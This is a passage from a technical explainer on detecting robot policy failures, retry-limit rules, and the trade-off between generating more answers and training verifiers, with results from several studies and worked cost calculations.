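The trained network's advantage over measuring distances is less certain. The distance method stores internal activity from past runs and checks whether the current activity is closer to the successes or the failures, similar to the charger robot's comparison with its nearest stored vectors. The trained network was 14 points better in one test, 3 to 4 points better in two, and 4 points worse in the fourth. The results average only three random choices of which tasks to hold back, so the small differences may not mean much.

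Both methods need failed runs as well as successful ones. For tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in total, and labelled only the outcome of each run. At a minute each, that would be 13 hours of robot time. Training this kind of detector takes more runs as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. A robot that fails half the time would produce 30 failures in about 60 runs, but one that fails once in a thousand tasks would need about 30,000. The researchers had a mild form of this problem in simulation, where they dropped a task because the policy succeeded 98 percent of the time.

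### Learning only from successes

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training detectors on successes alone, like the one-class classifiers for the charger robot. They record how the score develops over a set of successful runs and set a threshold above it that changes with time. The method, *conformal prediction*, guarantees a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5 percent, as long as new successful runs come from the same conditions.

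Averaged across tests, the best detector for each one had a *balanced accuracy* of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound runs without an alarm. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results somewhat inflates these figures, and very different monitors can have the same balanced accuracy. The table applies the loss formula to three monitors with a balanced accuracy of 76 percent, at a failure rate of 5 percent.

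| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0% | 26.6 |
| 76% | 24% | 20.4 |
| 100% | 48% | 14.1 |

Halving the failure rate instead would leave a loss of 25 units, so either option could be better. A team needs separate detection and false-alarm rates, which Xu and colleagues also report. If failures were rare, the order would reverse and the monitor with no false alarms would be the best of the three.

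The guarantee on false alarms broke down when conditions changed. In the real-world tests, two robot arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill. To change the conditions, the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand and put a blue spatula next to it, or used a green towel instead of the white and grey ones from training. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most detectors raised far too many false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting the thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting such runs for every new setting. Some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that these should perhaps count as failures.

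A more elaborate detector isn't always better. An earlier method, STAC, samples 256 possible movements at every step and checks whether they fit the previous plan. It took 1.45 seconds a step, compared with about 0.04 for the best of the trained detectors, and it usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. The trained detectors don't work everywhere either. When the *SAFE* researchers adapted the best two to policies that handle many tasks, both fell to about the level of guessing on new tasks with OpenVLA, although they did well with π0-FAST.

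Combining detectors can cover more kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which has one detector for erratic movements and another for a robot that moves smoothly without making progress. Cao and colleagues similarly pair alignment and progress checkers, and Sentinel's developers likewise warn that their two categories may not cover every failure. The progress detector uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge whether the robot is getting closer to its goal. *FailBench* (2026) examines how far such models can be trusted to judge a robot's success, while *SAFECAST* (2026) continues the work on trained detectors for vision-language-action models.

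### Asking for help after two failures

A robot can also check itself without any score by counting consecutive failures. After several in a row, something may be wrong that another attempt won't fix, and the robot can call a person. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested this rule on a small home-built arm with two learned policies. One places a cube in a tray and the other takes it out, so the robot can practise without anyone resetting the scene.

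Under the basic rule, the robot kept trying and asked for help only when the cube was out of reach. Under the retry limit, it also asked after two failures in a row. Robot time did not include the time when a person was helping.

| | Basic rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 30.9 min | 20.1 min |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |
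| Calls for a person per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The retry limit saved no robot time and doubled the rate of calls. Most of the additional human time went to retrieving cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which was bad luck, since it can happen under either rule. The retry limit stopped the robot three times. Two of those stops were unnecessary and accounted for only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds, though an interruption may burden a person more than its length suggests.

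The rule failed because the failure of one attempt did not predict the outcome of the next. The robot succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts (62 percent) to place the cube directly after a failed placement, and in 28 of 47 placement attempts (60 percent) overall. A reset therefore gave it no better chance than trying again. More than half of the failed placements also ended sooner than a typical successful one, so there was little time to save.

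The arm's limited competence made matters worse. If it fails to place the cube 40 percent of the time and failures are independent, it will fail twice in a row by chance about once in six tries. It failed to take the cube out only 2 times in 32. At that rate, two failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 250 tries, so they would be good evidence of a real problem. A retry limit of two therefore works better for a robot that rarely fails than for one that often fails.

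An earlier session had given the researchers reason to expect streaks of failures. The robot had failed twice from the same position when taking the cube out, with the gripper a centimetre or two too high, and it would have kept trying. Before the comparison, they retrained that policy with 25 more demonstrations that started from failures, and its success rate rose from 3 of 6 to 30 of 32. Better training may therefore have removed the failures that the retry limit could have caught, though six attempts are too few to be sure.

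The comparison covers only three sessions under one rule and two under the other, so the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. It also can't rule out a moderate tendency for failures to cluster. On a robot that does get stuck, the same limit might save a lot of time.

Telrandhe and Sharma also used the recorded data to test a rule under which the robot would ask for help only if a reset was likely to improve its chance of success enough to justify the person's time. A reset took 8.8 seconds and a success took about 50 seconds of robot time, so if both kinds of time are valued equally, a reset would have to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. The estimated improvement was below zero at all ten points where a reset was considered, so the robot would never have asked for help. The rule has not yet controlled the real arm, and on these data it does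 no better than the basic rule. It could do better only if the robot's chance of success differed between situations and there were enough past attempts to tell those situations apart.

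## Splitting a budget between a learned model and its verifier

The failure detectors for learned models can only raise an alarm. A *verifier* is a model that scores several candidate answers or actions, so that the system can use the best one or reject them all. Using the best candidate lowers the failure rate p in the loss formula, and rejecting them all raises the detection rate d. Generating and checking candidates both take computation, so researchers can give each task the same budget and see which helps more. They can also train either a generator or a verifier on the same data.

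### A verifier instead of a larger model

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a language model, the generator, on about 7,500 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers labelled a solution correct if it ended in the right answer. They then used these labels to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system used the one with the highest estimate.

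With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did slightly better than a model of 175 billion without one. However, the smaller model doesn't save computation on each problem. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times (600/175) as much computation as generating one with the large model. Reading them all with a verifier as big as the small model roughly doubles that.

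The verifier gave no benefit when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. A larger generator helped more than a larger verifier. Results improved up to 400 candidate solutions per problem and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a very large pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

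### Voting or checking at a fixed budget

The simplest rival to a verifier is majority voting. The model solves the same problem many times, and the system uses the most common final answer. Newer verifiers write out a step-by-step check of each solution before they give a verdict, and the system can average several such checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these written checks with voting at equal computation. If writing one solution takes one unit, then

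Computation = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For voting, V is zero. Their specially trained verifier could write checks twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2.

The table shows four ways to split a budget of 130 units. The last column is for a hard problem that the model solves in 5 percent of its attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

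| Checks per solution | Units per solution | Solutions within the budget | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (voting) | 1 | 130 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 43 | 89% |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 51% |
| 32 | 65 | 2 | 10% |

With 32 checks per solution, even a perfect verifier would solve this problem only 10 percent of the time. Voting, by contrast, has about six or seven correct solutions among its 130, but it chooses the right answer only if no wrong answer is more common. If a wrong answer is the most common, adding more solutions makes voting more likely to choose it. In the main experiment, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions.

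That experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on 128 competition problems from the MATH collection. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but the checks used more computation than this saved. Eight solutions with 32 checks each use 520 units, while voting over 32 solutions uses 32. Over the range of splits they tried, Singhi and colleagues found that verification needed 8 times the computation of voting to match it.

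They repeated the comparison with other models and tasks. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model and task | Computation needed to match voting | Best gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly doubled | 256 times |
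| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256 times |

For most budgets, it was better to generate more solutions and count votes. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority. The smallest gains in the table may mean little, because the GPQA test had only 64 questions, and a gain of 2.5 percent is fewer than two questions.

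Once a budget is large enough for verification, the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should both grow with it, but the number of solutions should grow faster. In the main experiment, the best number of solutions rose with the budget to the power of 0.57, and the best number of checks with the budget to the power of 0.39. A team with ten times the budget should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

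### What moves the crossover

When verification overtakes voting depends on how much computation a check takes and how good the check is. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, reduced the computation by returning to an earlier kind of verifier, which reads a solution once and returns only a score. Their verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and scores solutions from a model with 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions adds 2 percent to the computation, less than generating one more solution would. Written checks by a large verifier called Heimdall add about 155 percent.

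On AIME 2025, a single solution was right 51.9 percent of the time. With 32 solutions, choosing the one with the highest score gave 60.8 percent, voting gave 66.6, and combining the two gave 69.1. The best combination averages the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and subtracts a penalty if there are few of them. It did better than Heimdall's written checks up to a budget of about 35 solutions, after which the written checks did better. A small scoring model therefore makes some verification worthwhile even at very small budgets, but it also raises the accuracy that written checks must exceed to be worth using.

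Relying on the highest score alone is risky in other tests too. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), choosing the highest-scoring solution trailed a score-weighted vote by more than 10 percentage points when both methods used 128 solutions and the same computation to generate them. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) also uses a weighted vote, for models that run on small devices. A separate verifier could take up too much memory and time on these devices, so the scoring component reuses the generator's internal calculations.

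Stronger verifiers should also move the crossover, as Singhi and colleagues expected. Their trained verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same result. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests much newer models on questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B gives eight answers to each question, and a second model watches the video again and picks one. The second model also answers without seeing the candidates, to test whether it is selecting well or simply solving the question itself. The last column below follows from the differences the study reports.

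| Test and verifier | Majority vote | Verifier picks | Verifier answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| MLVU-Test, Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | 74.0% | 68.3% |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 84.1% |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 62.0% | 54.1% |

On TempCompass, the verifier beats the vote by 8 points but would do slightly better without seeing the eight candidate answers. A team with that result should use the second model as its generator and save the computation spent on producing the candidates. On VRBench, the vote is already right 91 percent of the time, and the verifier makes the result worse. Video-Holmes offers the strongest support for selection, because the verifier's choice beats both the vote and the verifier's own answers, but the verifier sometimes picked an answer that was not among the eight candidates. When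 the researchers stopped counting such picks as successes and corrected for the number of comparisons, they no longer claimed an advantage over the vote.

These results show that a much stronger verifier doesn't guarantee a gain, but they don't give a new crossover budget, because the second model's computation comes on top of the vote's. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the vote. Its verifier gave no gain where most solutions were already right. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the verifier cut the voting method's selection errors from 24.7 to 3.1 percent, counting only puzzles with both right and wrong solutions in the pool.

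A team can also vary the amount of checking by question. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trains a system to choose between no check, a light check, and a check in which the verifier first solves the problem itself. In tests with six models on a set of financial questions, a little selective checking brought substantial gains, and further checking brought diminishing gains. The system often matched or nearly matched the results of applying the heaviest check to every question, while using fewer tokens.

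### Training a robot's policy or its verifier

In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for robots, with training data as the budget. Vision-language-action models can fail on unusually worded instructions, so the researchers added 16 rewordings of each instruction to a set of recorded robot demonstrations. They used this enlarged set either to continue training a policy called π0 or to train a verifier while leaving π0 unchanged.

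The verifier learns which movements belong with which camera image and instruction. Training teaches it to score the true combination higher than combinations with movements from other demonstrations, so it needs no recorded failures. The trained detectors in *SAFE* do need them.

When the robot starts a task, a vision-language model rewords the user's instruction in eight ways. At each step, π0 proposes five short movement sequences for each wording, and the verifier scores all 40 against the original instruction. The robot chooses the wording with the highest average score and then carries out the best of its five sequences.

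Training the policy on the enlarged dataset took 16 times as much computation as training the original policy, and training the verifier on the same data took 3.8 times as much. The robot runs three verifiers together. If the 3.8 figure covers only one of them, training all three would take 11.4 times as much, which is still less than 16.

The table gives average success rates in simulation on four familiar tasks and three with unfamiliar objects and clutter. All the instructions had deliberately awkward wording, such as "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter".

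| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| Original policy, one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| Policy trained on the enlarged set | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| Original policy with verifier | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Policy trained on the enlarged set, with verifier | 65.5% | 62.0% |

Training the verifier instead of the policy gained 13 percentage points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. The paper's abstract gives 22 and 13 points, but those figures match the last row, where both the policy and the verifier use the additional data. The gain also varied by task, with stacking blocks improving from 24 to 51 percent and putting a carrot on a plate staying at 48.

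Part of the advantage may come from computation at run time, which the researchers did not hold equal. The policy without a verifier made one proposal per step, while the policy with a verifier made 40. A single random rewording barely changed the averages, so the rewordings alone don't explain the gain. But no baseline had the further-trained policy make 40 proposals and then choose by a simple vote or average. Singhi and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a strong alternative.

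On a real robot arm, the verifier raised the success rate by 30 percentage points on one task and 60 on the other, compared with the further-trained policy. Both tasks involved putting a particular object on a plate, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work. In another simulated benchmark with a newer policy, π0.5, the average success rate rose from 3.8 to 13.1 percent. Most of the gain came from one task, cleaning a pan, and the robot still failed the other two at least 94 percent of the time.

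The verifier adds only about 8 milliseconds per step, because it processes the image and instruction while the policy is working. Most of the delay comes from generating the candidates. With π0.5, one proposal takes 56 milliseconds, while generating and scoring 16 takes 453. The robot in the braking example, moving at 2 metres per second, would travel another 0.8 metres before each decision. Kwok and colleagues consider such delays acceptable for most tasks in which the robot moves slowly.

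Fewer candidates may be enough. In a test on recorded demonstrations, the average error of the chosen movement fell from 0.166 with one candidate to 0.149 with four and 0.147 with 16. Four candidates gave about nine-tenths of the improvement that 16 did, and with π0.5 they took 146 milliseconds rather than the 453 needed for 16. A smaller error on recorded movements doesn't guarantee more completed tasks, but a team could easily test whether it leads to them.

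A verifier can also greatly reduce a policy's success rate if it does not suit that policy. RoboMonkey, an earlier verifier with 7 billion parameters, reduced π0's success rate on familiar tasks from 41.5 to 7.5 percent. Its developers had trained it on movements from another policy, OpenVLA, and it evaluated single steps, whereas π0 plans several steps at once. Terrosi and colleagues' advice to reassess a controller and its monitor together after every change therefore applies to verifiers too.

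### When checking is easier than solving

A verifier can only be worth its computation if it recognises right answers more reliably than the generator produces them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied when this happens, with 37 language models and nine tasks. They consider a system that keeps generating solutions until the verifier accepts one. In the notation of the loss formula, with a as the share of right answers that the verifier rejects,

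Share of accepted answers that are right = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + p(1 − d)]

Suppose the generator is right half the time, and the verifier rejects 10 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent, so the verifier raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. The system needs an average of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 attempts to get an accepted answer, and the verifier checks each attempt. The formula assumes unlimited attempts, but it predicted the actual gains well in tests of 144 pairs of models with a limit of ten attempts.

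The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. In Sudoku, for example, a checker only has to confirm that the given numbers are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit once, while a solver may have to try many combinations. Verifiers helped less with factual recall, where checking an answer usually takes the same knowledge as producing it.

It is not settled whether models check facts better than they answer factual questions. An earlier study found that Qwen-2 did not, on one set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that this result reflects how well a model's sources cover a fact, not the absence of any gap between checking and answering. It also cites reports of models answering better than they could check, although on a different kind of task.

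Even within one task, some properties can be easy to check and others hard, as in van der Meulen's palindrome problem.

### Feedback from outside the model

A team doesn't need a learned verifier for Sudoku or Countdown, because a short program can apply the rules without mistakes. Software tests and formal proof checkers work the same way. A robot can use sensors, such as the one that registers when the charger robot is on its pad. All of these checks use information that doesn't come from the model, so the model's errors can't easily spread to them.

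Such feedback can be incomplete. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, and a gripper's success signal may show only that the gripper moved. Incomplete feedback is still useful for training. Cobbe and colleagues could label hundreds of thousands of solutions automatically by checking them against the known final answers, although this also labelled as correct some solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

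*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) studies systems that search hard for answers that a learned verifier scores highly. In very small experiments, this search made the verifier unreliable, and labels from real outcomes repaired it. The paper acknowledges that experiments on this scale can't establish that the repair would work for open-ended problems. But the problem isn't limited to toy systems, since the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 candidates is a milder form of it.

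### Errors that the solver and checker share

In the acceptance formula, the result depends heavily on how often the verifier rejects the particular mistakes its generator makes. If the verifier in the example shared some of the generator's misconceptions and rejected only 40 percent of the wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 75 to 60 percent, and the gain from verification would shrink from 25 percentage points to 10.

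Lu and colleagues found this pattern in real models, which gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. This is a correlation, and similar models may have other things in common, but it fits the joint failures that Knight and Leveson found among human programmers.

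Training models to reason better sharpened this contrast by improving their checks of unrelated models and reducing what they gained from checking themselves. One reason may be that these models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for another check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" occurred in 96 percent of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families.

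Self-checking is sometimes useful. In Singhi and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B checked their own solutions without special training and eventually beat voting, but only slightly and with at least 16 times the computation. In *Selecting or Solving?*, Qwen3.5-27B was right 58.95 percent of the time when it picked from its own answers, practically the same as voting's 58.90 percent. Voting is therefore the better default for a team that has the budget for only one model. If the team has the budget for a second, an unrelated model is a better choice than another copy of the first.

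### Knowing that every candidate is wrong

Most of these systems always give an answer, so their results measure how well a verifier chooses between answers. Rejecting wrong answers, which these results don't measure, can be much harder. Suppose a verifier scores the right answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8 on an easy question, and 0.4 and 0.3 on a hard one. It chooses correctly both times, but no single threshold would accept both right answers and reject both wrong ones.

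On Video-Holmes, all eight candidates were wrong for 21.2 percent of the questions. With the figures from the earlier example, recognising all of these questions would save an average of 0.212 × 900 = 191 units per question, while the verifier's better choices, which raised accuracy by 3.1 points, save 31. Recognising even a fifth of the questions with no correct candidate would save 38 units, provided that the system did not refuse any good answers.

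Kwok and colleagues tested whether their robot verifier would accept recorded movements and reject random ones. It accepted 78 percent of the recorded movements, and 76.5 percent of the movements it accepted were recorded ones. If the test used equal numbers of both, it rejected about 76 percent of the random ones. That may be good enough for choosing among 40 candidates, but as an alarm it would often interrupt the robot needlessly. In a task with ten movements, if the verifier's errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 92 percent of runs in which the robot made no mistakes. The policy's own mistakes are probably also harder to recognise than random movements. The verifier's scores tended to decline steadily during failed runs, so an alarm based on the trend might work better.

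*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) directly studies how to reject wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems. Its method divides a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and checks whether each one is real. The comparison method takes a vote among up to 64 overall judgements of the solution. At every token budget shown, the new method rejected at least as many wrong solutions as the comparison method, with both held to the same limit on rejecting correct ones. Each result uses whichever of several settings did best on the test data, so a team that had to choose its settings in advance might do somewhat worse.

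### From computation to engineers' hours

These studies measure the benefit of moving resources between the model and its verifier, which the charger robot's line counts could not. But the resources they move are computation or data, and a month of an engineer's time doesn't convert into either at a fixed rate. For example, voting takes only a few lines of code, while a trained verifier needs data, training runs and tests, and a team may have to repeat this work when the generator changes.

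To train a verifier, Singhi and colleagues had the generator write four solutions to each of 7,500 problems and a stronger model, GPT-4o, write four checks of each solution. They then removed the checks with a wrong verdict from the total of 120,000. They could automate nearly all of this work only because the right answers were already available. A team without known answers would have to pay people to label solutions or, with a robot, record the outcomes of real runs.

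Training a verifier can save more computation than the effort it takes. Singhi and colleagues found that an untrained verifier used up to 16 times as much computation as a trained one. At that ratio, if the untrained verifier uses 16 units per task, the trained one saves 15. If training takes the equivalent of 100,000 units, the savings make up for it after 6,667 tasks. If the trained verifier instead needs half as much computation as the untrained one, it saves 8 units per task, and making up for the training takes 12,500 tasks.

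Kwok and colleagues' robot has the opposite trade-off. Training the verifier takes less computation than training the policy further, but generating 40 candidates at every step uses more computation for as long as the robot operates. A laboratory with one robot may benefit from using the verifier, while a company with thousands of robots might save enough computation during operation to make up for training the policy longer, even if its robots succeed somewhat less often.
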